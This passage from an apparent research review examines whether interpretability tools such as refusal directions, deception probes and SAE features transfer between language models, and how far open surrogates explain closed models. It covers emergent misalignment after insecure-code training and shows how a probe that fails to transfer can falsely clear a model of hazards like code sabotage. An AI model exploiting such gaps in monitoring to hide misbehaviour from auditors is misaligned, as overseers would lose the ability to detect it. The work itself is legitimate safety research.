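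Refusal runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and runs below 0.8 recovered 4%. However, no single threshold suits every tool. The general map recovered 54% for refusal with a coverage of 0.88, but 77% for TruthfulQA with a coverage of only 0.64. Coverage also doesn't help to choose between source models when the fitting data stay the same. To compare sources, Armstrong and colleagues inserted mapped source activations into the target and measured how much its next-token predictions changed. Choosing the source that changed them least raised refusal recovery under the general map from 54% to 67%. The best choice in hindsight would have given 80%.

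The same reasoning explains an earlier finding that maps between models fail on subject areas they weren't fitted on. Maps fitted on one of the nine domains predicted new activations from that domain with an average R² of 0.48, but scored −1.94 on the other eight. (R² is 1 for perfect prediction and negative when the map does worse than always predicting the domain's average.) A single map fitted on all nine domains reached 0.47. A map fitted on eight domains scored −0.62 on the ninth, so varied prompts are a poor substitute for prompts from the target domain.

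Directions and probes for rare material may transfer worst. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) carried probes, steering vectors and SAE weights between models of different sizes. In language-steering tests, vectors built in Gemma-2-2B were 42% accurate for Czech and 31% for Bulgarian, while those carried from Gemma-2-9B were 2% and 1% accurate. Vectors for languages more common in web text transferred better. Low coverage of rare languages would produce this pattern, but so would a real difference in how the two models represent them.

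This limits auditors in two ways. First, someone has to know which prompts the tool works on, which is easy for refusal but much harder for a behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances. Second, the score is computed almost entirely from the source model. The proof assumes that the target model has a matching direction, so high coverage can't show that one exists.

### A test in which random directions did as well

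*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment Across Language Model Families* (Syed, 2026) reports less encouraging results on emergent misalignment, a behaviour closer to what auditors worry about. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated tasks. Syed trained four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families, on about 6,000 examples of insecure code.

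After this training, the models often put code into answers that didn't call for it. Across 115 prompts, Syed counted 4 such answers from each model before the training and between 43 and 76 after it. The count is a convenient sign that the training has affected other tasks, though unwanted code is not very harmful.

Syed computed a direction for each model by subtracting its average last-layer activation before the training from its average after. Removing this direction from the retrained model cut the count by 21 to 51 answers. In three of the four models, random directions of the same size had almost no effect. In the fourth, Gemma, the effect depended on which random direction Syed drew.

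Syed then carried each direction into the other three models with a ridge map. In six of the twelve pairs, the count fell by 13 to 46 answers, or 11 to 40% of the prompts. But control directions also lowered the count. Syed tried a random direction, one perpendicular to the carried direction, and one from the wrong layer or source. A pair failed a control if the control direction achieved at least half of the carried direction's reduction. All six pairs failed at least one control, and four failed all three. The smallest reduction, 13 answers in Llama, is also doubtful because Llama's count without steering varied between 72 and 83 from one run to the next.

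Syed concludes that the transferred directions affect behaviour by disturbing the model generally, not by targeting the misalignment. Without the controls, an auditor would have reported six successful transfers.

### What could explain the disagreement?

The models themselves are an unlikely cause. Three of Syed's four also served as targets for Armstrong and colleagues, who recovered at least 97% of the refusal effect in every target when the map had seen task prompts. The two experiments differ in most other respects:

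| | Armstrong and colleagues | Syed |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Refusal, correctness, sentiment | Change caused by insecure-code training |
| Relative depth | 0.5 or 0.75 | Last layer |
| Prompts used to fit the map | 5,400, plus task prompts | 115 |
| Ridge penalty | Chosen for each map | 1 for every pair |
| Size of the carried vector | Set to that of the native one | Set by the map and a multiplier |
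| Effect tested | Refusal appears or disappears | Unwanted code disappears |

**Model size.** Transfer can work in small models. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Ayushi Agarwal's *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models* (2026) found that steering carries over for most concepts in models above roughly 1.7 billion parameters and gets worse below that. But Armstrong and colleagues' own two targets below that size recovered 97% and 102%. They also report that Oozeer and colleagues (2025) carried vectors for refusal and for removing backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger phrase sets off) between models of at most 3 billion parameters. Oozeer and colleagues fitted each map on data from the task itself, which is what one would do for good coverage.

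Agarwal's result may also depend on how strongly the models were steered because, as Pinto notes, Agarwal measured a win rate at a chosen strength.

Using the last layer and having little data probably made each other's effects worse in Syed's test. In the mapping tests by Armstrong and colleagues, a map fitted on all 5,400 questions had an R² of 0.47 halfway through the models and 0.34 at the last layer. With 600 questions spread over the same domains, the R² was 0.27 halfway through and only 0.03 at the last layer. Syed worked at the last layer with 115 prompts, so the map may well have predicted almost nothing.

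Syed used the same penalty for every pair, but the scale of activations differs enormously between model families. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, the average variance per dimension was about 0.01 in a Llama model and several thousand in a Gemma model. At those scales, a penalty of 1 would shrink almost everything carried out of Llama and almost nothing carried out of Gemma. Syed found that directions from Llama had no effect in any target model, while those from Gemma had an effect in all three, and took this as a sign that some families are better sources than others. The fixed penalty might be a simpler explanation, but nobody has checked. The variances also come from middle layers of larger models than Syed's.

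Syed tested random directions of two lengths in Qwen, using the same prompts. Those matched in length to Qwen's native direction changed at most two answers. Those matched to the direction carried from Gemma removed unwanted code from more than 20 answers, at least half as much as the carried direction removed. The most likely explanation is that the carried vector was much longer than the native one, and any vector of that length would have disrupted the model. Rescaling the carried vector to the native length, as Armstrong and colleagues do, would show whether its direction matters.

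Suppressing a behaviour is weaker evidence of a targeted effect than inducing one. Almost any disturbance might stop a model from adding unwanted code, but only a fairly specific one will make it decline to list jobs in programming.

Syed's direction may also be harder to cover with the fitting data. A refusal direction separates two kinds of prompt, and an auditor can include both kinds. Syed's direction separates two versions of a model on the same prompts, so to be sure of covering it, the auditor would have to pair activations from the retrained source with activations from a target that had changed in the same way. But the auditor is trying to find out whether the target has changed in that way.

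No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. On the evidence so far, the poor map and the length of the carried vectors explain Syed's result better than the idea that the models share nothing. Still, no experiment has shown specific transfer through a linear map for emergent misalignment.

By contrast, the evidence of specific transfer is strong for ordinary words. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) computes, for each word, the direction that most raises a model's tendency to produce it, at that point in the text or later. Steering towards "dog" should then also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". The paper fits maps between models on 6,000 words and uses them to carry the directions for 300 other words across 56 pairs of models from different families. It then compares each carried direction's side effects on 2,499 further words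 with those of the target model's own direction.

With a ridge map, the rank correlation between the two sets of side effects was 0.85 halfway through the models and 0.78 at a relative depth of 0.87. A pure rotation, which is much less able to construct a matching vector, gave 0.78 and 0.72 at the same depths. When the researchers fitted the rotation on mismatched words, the correlation was about zero. A random push could not reproduce such a detailed pattern, and the result at 0.87 shows that transfer is possible even in late layers. However, words are a favourable case because every language model has an output for each of them and the researchers know in advance which ones correspond.

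*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model's entire activation state, rather than a single direction, could be carried between four models of different designs. For the three pairs that generate text in the same basic way, a learned map picked out the right activation in the target model 45 to 50% of the time. The paper concludes that transferred states can drive the target's output in some architectures but not in others.

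### Do probes carry over better than steering vectors?

An auditor who only wants to detect something needs a probe, and some evidence suggests that probes transfer between models better than steering directions do. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tested both on truthfulness and sentiment in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model, each with 8 to 12 billion parameters. It fitted the maps between models on 12,800 neutral texts, with no task prompts. It made twelve comparisons, one for each of the two concepts in each of the six ordered pairs of models.

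Transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the native probe's performance above chance. Transferred steering vectors kept 44 to 93% of the native effect, and did worse than the corresponding probe in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Part of this gap is a measurement effect, because the native probes were close to perfect and scores near the maximum understate losses. On a scale without a maximum, the probes kept 65 to 79%, still more than the steering vectors in nine comparisons. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria the study had set in advance. The maps between models also fitted the test texts less well than neutral text, so fitting them on task prompts might have narrowed the gap.

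The study also found that the best probe and the best steering vector for a concept are different directions, even within one model. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe changed the model's answers only 21 to 64% as much as steering with the difference of averages, at the same level of side effects. An auditor who wants to detect a concept and then test whether it drives behaviour should therefore use a separate vector for each task.

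It is also possible to carry a probe without fitting a map at all. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, ran every model on the same few hundred anchor texts a₁, …, aₖ and described each new text x by its angles to them:

r(x) = [angle(x, a₁), angle(x, a₂), …, angle(x, aₖ)]

The method describes each text by a list of the angles between its activations and those of k anchor texts. It first joins the activations from all layers into one long vector, so nobody has to choose a layer. The list has k entries whatever the size of the model, so a probe trained on one model's lists can be applied to another's. The probe relies on texts having roughly the same angles to the anchors in both models. For example, a text that lies close to the third anchor and far from the tenth in the source should also do so in the target.

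Bakker and Louizos tested this on models from several families, using other labelled models to choose the best source for each target. On average, the carried probes kept 91% of the native probe's above-chance performance at predicting which answer to a trivia question was correct, 88% at predicting whether a solution to a mathematics problem would be right, and 85% at recognising unsafe responses. A trivia probe carried from a 1-billion-parameter Llama to the 70-billion-parameter one had an AUC of 0.948, compared with 0.960 for a native probe, but the reverse transfer was close to chance.

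Some carried probes failed completely, which is not apparent from the averages. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the model's own probe predicted whether its mathematics was correct with an AUC of about 0.785, but the carried probe scored 0.524, barely better than guessing. On TruthfulQA, every probe carried into Llama-3.2-3B was near chance, although that model's own probe worked well. In both cases, the target model contained the information, but the carried probe didn't detect it. Unlike the source models, GPT-OSS sends each token through only some of its parameters. Whether that caused the failure can't be determined from this experiment, and probes for trivia carried over to the same model without trouble.

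Finding out which case applies requires labelled examples from the target model, which reusing the probe was meant to avoid. A few dozen might be enough to reveal a probe that performs little better than chance, and that is still less work than training and validating a new one.

Many auditors care most about deception, but the evidence that deception probes transfer between models is thin. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on three small models (a Qwen, a Phi-3 and a SmolLM2) and applied each probe to the other two models, with AUCs between 0.87 and 0.98. However, the models lied because prompt templates told them to, and *Rift* acknowledges that the transfer is partly entangled with the structure of the prompts. A probe that only detected instructions to lie would score well on this test but miss a model that deceives without being told to.

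### Carrying a tool that explains activations

Some newer tools describe activations in words. In a natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, one language model turns an activation vector into a short text and another is trained to reconstruct the vector from that text. Training such a pair takes a lot of compute, and each pair is specific to one layer of one model.

A small experiment tried to reuse the describing half of one model's tool on another model's features. It took 45 SAE features from Qwen2.5-7B, mapped their directions into Gemma-3-27B with a ridge map fitted on Wikipedia sentences, and had Gemma's tool describe them. It then compared these descriptions with those from Qwen's own tool, using a standard measure of text similarity. On average, Gemma's description of a feature scored 0.16 higher against Qwen's description of the same feature than against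 Qwen's descriptions of the others. Mixing in a typical Gemma activation raised this difference to 0.21.

So the general subject usually survived, but the details sometimes didn't. For example, Qwen's tool linked one feature to preparing food, while Gemma's tool linked it to preparing mushrooms. A transferred probe that fails tends to score no better than chance, which a few labelled examples will reveal, but a transferred description can be fluent and specific even when it is wrong. The experiment covered one pair of models and 45 features, so it supports using such descriptions only as suggestions to test in the target model.

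### What does carrying save?

An auditor who can fit a map could instead use the same prompts to build a tool directly in the target model. Armstrong and colleagues compared the two options. To build the tool without labels, they used the direction along which the target's activations for those prompts vary most. The table shows recovery for refusal and correctness, and for sentiment it shows the difference in accuracy from the target's full native probe, in percentage points.

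| Tool and number of prompts | Carried, no target labels | Built in target, no labels | Built in target, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, 16 of each kind | 103% | 92% | 97% |
| Correctness (ARC), 10 questions | 44% | −76% | 70% |
| Correctness (ARC), 200 questions | 88% | −14% | 109% |
| Correctness (TruthfulQA), 200 questions | 98% | 86% | 101% |
| Sentiment, 10 reviews | −3.6 | −22.3 | −12.7 |
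| Sentiment, 256 reviews | +0.8 | −22.3 | +1.6 |

Transferring a refusal direction from another model saves the auditor no work. The auditor has to collect harmful and harmless prompts anyway, and labelling each prompt as one or the other is enough to find the direction in the target model itself. The transfer is still interesting as evidence that the two models share a mechanism.

For correctness and sentiment, a carried direction or probe does replace labels, because the main variation in the target's activations is mostly about something else. A sentiment probe carried with the help of 10 unlabelled reviews was 9 points more accurate than one built from 10 labelled reviews. The number of labels replaced is modest. Armstrong and colleagues estimate that the carried ARC direction is as useful as about 25 labelled questions, and a direction found in the target itself with 50 labelled questions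 works better.

Carrying a direction or probe over from another model would save more when labels are scarce or expensive, such as when an expert has to judge whether a model's long answer was deliberately misleading. No experiment has measured the saving for such a concept. An auditor with no labels would probably get somewhat worse steering than the table suggests, because Armstrong and colleagues used labels to tune the steering.

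All the tools in that comparison are single directions. Armstrong and colleagues did not test SAE features or circuits, and say that these may need maps of a different form. Chen and colleagues did transfer SAEs from smaller models to larger ones through a linear map, and found that starting from the transferred SAE can halve the compute needed to train one for the larger model. The auditor still has to finish the training in the target model and check the features there. Circuits are harder to transfer, because a map between residual streams doesn't identify the heads and neurons involved.

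## What can an open model show about a closed one?

The maps that transfer directions and probes between models need activations from both. If a developer offers a model only through an API, outside programs can send it text and receive its output, but they can't get its activations. Unless the developer lets an evaluator work inside the company, an outsider can only study an open model as a surrogate and test through the API whether the two models behave as they would if they worked the same way internally.

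In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) use the term "surrogate problem" for the question of when measurements on an open model justify a claim about a closed one. They tested 11 models on reading and reasoning questions. The models often gave similar answers, but the parts of the text those answers depended on matched only moderately between models. Similarity in attention patterns barely predicted whether those parts would match.

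### One number from the last layer

Some APIs return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the most likely next tokens. The difference between two of them measures the model's last layer, even for someone who can't see that layer.

At the position where the answer will begin, the last layer produces a vector z. The model also has a fixed vector u for every token in its vocabulary. It scores each token t by the inner product z · u(t), then turns the scores into probabilities:

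P(t) = exp(z · u(t)) / S

where S is the sum of exp(z · u) over the whole vocabulary. Taking logarithms gives

log P(t) = z · u(t) − log S

An outsider doesn't know S, but it is the same for every token, so it cancels when we subtract one log-probability from another:

ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false) = z · (u(true) − u(false)) = z · v

The quantity ℓ, called the log-odds, is positive when the model gives "true" the higher probability, negative when it gives "false" the higher probability and zero when the two are equally likely. The equation shows that ℓ also measures how far z extends along one direction, v, which separates the two answers. It therefore captures very little of z, a vector with thousands of entries. The equation is slightly approximate in practice, because Chlenski and colleagues add up the probabilities of nine variants of each answer, such as "True" and "TRUE", and the cancellation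 is exact only for single tokens.

### The same answer for different reasons

Suppose two models read this passage and must say whether it is true that the Alder Bridge is closed to cars:

1. The Alder Bridge opened in 1932.
2. Since 2015, only pedestrians and cyclists may cross it.
3. Drivers use the tunnel upstream.

Both models give "true" a probability of 0.90 and "false" a probability of 0.09, so both have a log-odds of log(0.90/0.09), or 2.30. We now delete one sentence at a time and ask again. The attribution of sentence i is the amount by which the log-odds falls:

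Δℓᵢ = ℓ(full prompt) − ℓ(prompt without sentence i)

| Sentence deleted | Log-odds, model A | Attribution, model A | Log-odds, model B | Attribution, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | – | 2.30 | – |
| 1 | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 1.61 | 2.08 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 2.08 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 1.61 |

Model A relies mostly on the rule about who may cross, while model B relies mostly on the remark about the tunnel. An auditor who compared only their answers and confidence levels would find no difference.

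Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation, r², between two models' log-odds across many prompts. Attribution fidelity is r² between their attributions across all the deleted pieces of text. An r² of 0 means that a straight-line fit from one model's values explains none of the variation in the other's, and 1 means that it explains all of it. For the attributions in the table, r² is 0.07.

### How closely eleven models agreed

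Chlenski and colleagues had full access to five open models: Llama-3.1-8B and four Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used six more through APIs: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three large Llama models. Meta has released those Llama models openly, so only three of the 11 models are closed.

Their main benchmark was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions about short passages. They deleted each sentence of the prompt in turn, including the instructions and the question. They did the same with ANLI, where the model judges whether a statement follows from a text; WinoGrande, where it fills a blank with one of two options; and RACE, a set of reading exams with four choices per question. Because ANLI and RACE have more than two possible answers, they replaced r² with a score equivalent to linear CKA for those two, so the values in those rows shouldn't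 be compared with the others. The table gives medians over all 55 pairs of models, and over the 30 pairs that match an open model with one behind an API.

| Benchmark | Prediction, all pairs | Attribution, all pairs | Prediction, open with API | Attribution, open with API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, sentences deleted | 0.718 | 0.451 | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| BoolQ, single words deleted | 0.719 | 0.168 | 0.672 | 0.130 |
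| ANLI, round 1 | 0.531 | 0.308 | 0.457 | 0.239 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 0.443 | 0.265 | 0.410 | 0.203 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 0.520 | 0.291 | 0.475 | 0.223 |
| WinoGrande | 0.224 | 0.152 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| RACE | 0.791 | 0.334 | 0.751 | 0.314 |

Prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in 360 of the 385 comparisons. Agreement got worse as the explanations got finer, so a surrogate that is moderately informative about which sentence matters provides very little information about which word does. Noise in the APIs can't account for this, because the drop was just as large between open models, whose outputs don't vary from run to run.

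Choosing a surrogate from the same family helped only a little. On BoolQ, attribution fidelity was 0.489 within families and 0.439 between them. The comparison closest to an audit pairs an open model with a model behind an API from the same family, but there were only three such pairs, all Llamas. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, an obvious candidate for studying a GPT model, was not among the 11.

Chlenski and colleagues also found a gap between the two kinds of fidelity when they changed the models' instructions instead of deleting text. They gave each model ten alternative system prompts for the third round of ANLI and measured how much each one shifted the log-odds. The answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were closely correlated, with an r² of 0.84 on average, but the r² between the shifts was only 0.095. Auditors routinely change instructions, and even a sibling model from the same developer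 may be a poor guide to how a new instruction will affect the model being audited.

### Is 0.451 high or low?

Two models' attributions could correlate even if neither model responded to the content of the text. To measure how much correlation arises this way, Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's attributions among segments that played the same role at the same position, in prompts with the same correct answer and the same answers from both models. After the shuffle, r² was still 0.175. Nearly all of that came from the question, since deleting the question moves any model away from whatever answer it gave. For the passage sentences alone, r² was 0.404 before the shuffle and 0.017 after it, so the models share something about how they use the evidence.

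Some APIs return slightly different numbers each time, so the highest r² that could be observed between two models is a little below 1. Each model was run five times. The attributions from two runs had a correlation of 0.953 for GPT-4o and 0.958 for GPT-4.1. If the noise in the two models is independent, r² between them can't exceed the product of these correlations, 0.913, which was the lowest ceiling for any pair. Correcting every pair for its ceiling raises the median r² only from 0.451 to 0.455.

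The repeated runs also showed that a closed model can change while keeping the same name. Gemini gave identical outputs in all five repeats, but its attributions correlated at only 0.925 with those collected about two months earlier. Any comparison between a surrogate and a closed model should therefore include the date it was made.

The APIs also returned only the 19 most likely tokens. When a model is almost certain of "true", "false" may not be on the list, and then nobody can compute the log-odds. On BoolQ, Chlenski and colleagues left out these cases, which made up about 15% of the segments for GPT-4.1, so their results omit the prompts on which the closed models were most certain. On ANLI, between 13.5% and 51% of the answer scores were missing, depending on the model. Chlenski and colleagues filled in low values for them, so the exact figures for closed models on that benchmark deserve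 little weight.

### Similar attention, different reasons

For the five open models, Chlenski and colleagues could also compare internal measurements, which they call mechanistic fidelity. One was the attention each sentence receives when the model is about to answer, averaged over all heads and layers. The median r² between two models was 0.904, so the models distribute their attention in nearly the same way. But one model's attention barely predicted another model's attributions, with a median r² of 0.002.

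Part of the reason is that attention can't be negative, whereas an attribution is negative when a sentence counts against the answer "true". Ignoring the attribution's sign raises r² to 0.20. For passage sentences alone, r² is 0.14, or 0.11 after allowing for longer sentences receiving more attention. So attention carries some information about how much a sentence matters, but almost none about which answer it favours.

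Other internal measurements did better. Deleting a sentence changes the last-layer vector by Δz, and the attribution depends on both the size of this change and its direction:

Δℓ = Δz · v = ‖Δz‖ · ‖v‖ · cos(Δz, v)

On passage sentences, the size ‖Δz‖ in an open model predicted the size of another model's attributions with an r² of 0.425. This is the most encouraging result for learning about closed models from open ones, because the other models included some behind APIs. But it covers only how much a sentence matters. The models agreed much less on the cosine, which determines the sign, with an r² of 0.137 on the same sentences.

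An auditor can also obtain the surrogate's attributions by deleting sentences, without looking inside it. On the signed attributions, this test did better than any internal measurement. The researchers call this pattern an access-validity inversion because the signals requiring the most access were the least informative about what drives another model's answers.

That conclusion applies to quite crude internal measurements. An average over every attention head would hide a single important head. Nobody has yet run the same comparison with steering vectors, SAE features or circuits, and Chlenski and colleagues list the first two among the signals they want to test next.

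### What the gap between the two scores means

*Surrogate Fidelity* stated in the abstract of an earlier version that prediction fidelity "substantially overstates" behavioural fidelity. The November 2026 version words this more cautiously, because much of the gap comes from combining true and false questions in one correlation.

For example, suppose that on four questions whose answer is "true", model A has log-odds of 5, 5, 7 and 7, and model B has 5, 7, 5 and 7. The two models' confidence is unrelated, so r² is zero. If we add four questions whose answer is "false", with the same numbers but negative, r² over all eight questions is 0.95, only because both models get every answer right. Attributions are mostly unaffected by this because each one is the difference between two log-odds for the same question.

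When Chlenski and colleagues separated the questions by correct answer, the gap mostly disappeared. It reversed when they also kept only the questions that both models answered correctly:

| BoolQ questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
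| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The last two rows exaggerate the reversal somewhat. Keeping only questions that both models got right removes every case where their log-odds had opposite signs, and narrowing a variable's range this way tends to lower its correlations. Still, models agree on which answer is right, much less on their confidence in it, and moderately on which sentences matter, so it is too simple to say that they agree on the answer but not on why.

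For an auditor, the level of attribution fidelity matters more than the gap between it and prediction fidelity. An attribution fidelity of around 0.4 between an open model and one behind an API means the surrogate's explanation doesn't account for more than half of the variation, however high the prediction fidelity is. Prediction fidelity still helps in choosing a surrogate. Across the 55 pairs on BoolQ, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.94, so the model whose answers best match the target's usually also has the best-matching attributions.

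### Where Qwen explains GPT-4o

Because a median over thousands of prompts hides large differences between them, Chlenski and colleagues looked at individual prompts for GPT-4o and its best open surrogate, Qwen2.5-14B. They found a way to predict on which prompts the surrogate would be reliable.

They defined the surrogate's support on a prompt as the most that any single passage sentence favours the surrogate's answer. In the bridge example, model A's support is 1.61. Computing support requires no access to the closed model. They then checked how often the same passage sentence was the most influential for both Qwen and GPT-4o.

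On the third of prompts where Qwen's support was highest, its top sentence matched GPT-4o's 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the rest. On the high-support prompts, a sentence picked at random would have matched GPT-4o's 29% of the time. The sentence that shares the most words with the question, which can be found without a model, would have matched 63% of the time. Much of the 82% therefore reflects questions that are easy to explain, and Qwen adds 19 percentage points over the word-matching rule.

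The pattern held for the other five API models. Across all six, agreement was 76 to 86% on high-support prompts and 43 to 53% on other prompts. Llama-3.1-8B worked almost as well as Qwen as a surrogate. On Qwen's high-support prompts, two API models agreed with each other 78% of the time, so Qwen was about as good a surrogate for an API model as another API model would have been.

Qwen's confidence, by contrast, did not help predict whether top sentences would match. They matched slightly less often on the prompts where Qwen was most confident than on the others. A model can be highly confident in an answer without relying on any single sentence, for example when several sentences support it or when the question alone is enough.

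The surrogate answered "true" to most of the high-support prompts (82 to 86%, depending on the surrogate). For "false" answers, high support was a much weaker sign of agreement. A claim is often false because of what the passage leaves out, and deleting a sentence can't reveal the effect of missing information. The same difficulty would arise in an audit of omissions, such as a model's failure to mention a risk.

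The surrogate, Qwen, also explained the closed models' mistakes only when it made them too. When a target answered wrongly and Qwen gave the same wrong answer, their top sentences matched on 66 to 80% of high-support prompts. When Qwen answered correctly instead, they matched on 40 to 49%, no better than on low-support prompts. An auditor usually wants to understand what the target does wrong, and the surrogate is least reliable for that unless it makes the same mistakes.

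Another way to find reliable prompts is to check the surrogate against the target directly. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a cheap model and an expensive one respond alike to small changes around a given input, and uses the cheap model's explanation only if they do. It reports over 90% fidelity across seven tasks and 12 models, including GPT-4o. That figure isn't comparable with an r² of 0.45 because it measures something else. The method mainly saves money on explaining which inputs matter, and doesn't address the circuits or directions behind their effects.

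### What current APIs expose

All of these tests need the probabilities of at least two possible answers, which are mostly unavailable for the newest closed models. The closed models in the study are older. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026, though both were still available through the API at the time (OpenAI, 2026). The study includes no Claude, GPT-5 or GPT-6 models.

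*Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, says to remove requests for log-probabilities unless the model's reasoning is off. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the guide, so log-probabilities are unavailable for those two.

Log probabilities are less consistently available from GPT-5 models. Users in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* report that the original GPT-5 models returned none. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users obtained some from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. However, one user found that asking GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 for two or more alternative tokens caused a server error, and log-odds can't be calculated without an alternative. The request later worked for GPT-5.4 but failed for its smaller version.

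Google has reduced access to log-probabilities in its newer Gemini models. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Google's cloud platform as a way to see why the model chose one word over another. A user later reported that the feature had stopped working for Gemini 3 and 3.1 (*Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*). J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a fault and was told it was intended for all 3.X models (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned log-probabilities.

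Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a service that lets software written for OpenAI's API send requests to Claude models. It lists the fields for requesting log-probabilities as ignored, so setting them returns no log-probabilities and causes no error.

An auditor could instead ask the same question many times and count the answers. With 100 samples, a log-odds of about 2.3 would have a standard error of roughly 0.35, small enough to detect the main sentence in the bridge example. But the method fails when the model almost always gives the same answer. Some of GPT-4.1's log-odds on BoolQ were above 30, where the less likely answer would appear about once in ten trillion samples.

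Reasoning models raise a further difficulty. Such a model writes a chain of reasoning r before it answers, and the chain differs from run to run. The probability of the answer to a prompt x is then an average over all the chains it might have written:

P(true | x) = Σ P(r | x) · P(true | x, r), summed over r

This average doesn't come from a single last-layer vector, so the equation ℓ = z · v no longer applies to it. An auditor can still test behaviour by deleting a sentence and counting how often the answer changes, but the result doesn't measure any one internal state. Where the API allows it, turning reasoning off makes the equation apply again, but the auditor is then studying the model in a mode that may differ from how most people use it for difficult tasks.

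### Pairing a mechanism with a behaviour

Researchers who use a surrogate usually argue by analogy. They find that a mechanism in an open model causes some behaviour, observe the same behaviour in a closed model and suggest that the same mechanism causes it there. This argument is weaker if many other mechanisms could produce the behaviour. The small networks that Zhong and colleagues trained got the same sums right with either the clock or the pizza algorithm, so an outsider could not have worked out which one a closed network used from its correct sums alone.

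The argument is stronger when the mechanism predicts something that other candidate mechanisms don't. For example, an outsider with access to the network's output scores could check whether the strength of the signal depends on how far apart the two numbers are, which would point to the pizza algorithm. A pairing that passes such a test supports the claim that the closed model computes its answer in a way that has the same telltale effect. It can't show where the computation happens or which direction in the model's activations it uses.

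A failed prediction can be more informative than a successful one. If two models' attributions on the same prompts are not proportional to each other, the derivation implies that deleting the same text moves their last-layer vectors differently along the direction that separates the answers. An outsider can establish this from log-probabilities alone. The models may still have something in common in earlier layers. When Chlenski and colleagues applied the output step to each layer of the open models, r² between attributions stayed below about 0.08 for the first half of the layers and then rose to about 0.40 at the end. The direction that separates "true" from "false" has little to do with what the early and middle layers compute, and steering with a refusal direction often works best in the middle layers. Low attribution fidelity is therefore not evidence that a closed model lacks a refusal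 direction like Llama's.

A pairing for refusal would need its own test. An auditor could take several hundred borderline requests, measure how far each one moves Llama-3.1-70B along its refusal direction, and check whether the closed model refuses the requests that move Llama furthest. This needs no log-probabilities, because refusals are visible in the output. The test needs a baseline, though, because both models could be reacting to the same alarming words, much as word matching alone accounted for 63% agreement with GPT-4o. If Llama's direction predicted the closed model's refusals much better than a simple classifier of the wording did, the auditor would have reason to think that the closed model recognises harm in a similar way, but would not know whether it uses a single direction to do so.

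## What false assurances follow from assuming transfer?

When a probe developed on one model finds nothing in another, either the hazard is absent or the probe doesn't work in the new model. An auditor who overlooks the second possibility will report a clean result even if the test could not have found the problem. The less likely the probe was to transfer, the more misleading that report is.

### How much risk does a clean result leave?

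Suppose an auditor puts the chance of some hazard, such as a tendency to sabotage code, at 10%. A native probe detects the hazard 90% of the time when it is present, and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when it is absent. If the probe stays silent, Bayes' rule gives the remaining risk:

P(hazard | silent) = (0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.010 / 0.865 ≈ 1.2%

Now suppose the auditor carries the probe over from another model, with an even chance that it transfers. If it transfers, it works as well as the native one. If it doesn't, it fires 5% of the time whether or not the hazard is present. It therefore detects a real hazard with probability 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475, and misses it with probability 0.525:

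P(hazard | silent) = (0.10 × 0.525) / (0.10 × 0.525 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.0525 / 0.9075 ≈ 5.8%

An auditor who treated the carried probe as a native one would report a fifth of the true risk. The same formula gives the result for other chances of transfer:

| Chance that the probe transfers | Risk left after a silent probe |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 2.1% |
| 75% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| 25% | 7.9% |
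| 0% | 10.0% |

These inputs are only illustrative, but the calculation also shows why running more tests may not help. If two native probes made independent errors and neither flagged anything, the remaining risk would be 0.12%. Two carried probes that depend on the same map would either both work or both fail. With an even chance of transfer, adding the second would lower the risk only from 5.8% to 5.3%, and an auditor could run dozens more and still learn very little.

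### Looking in the wrong place

A tool developed on one model can fail on another because the auditor applies it where the mechanism isn't. For example, someone who steers Qwen2.5-72B halfway through its layers sees no refusals. The position in the text also matters. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which Ma and Rui intervened on the rhymes that models plan, and the effect varied with the model and the position of the intervention.

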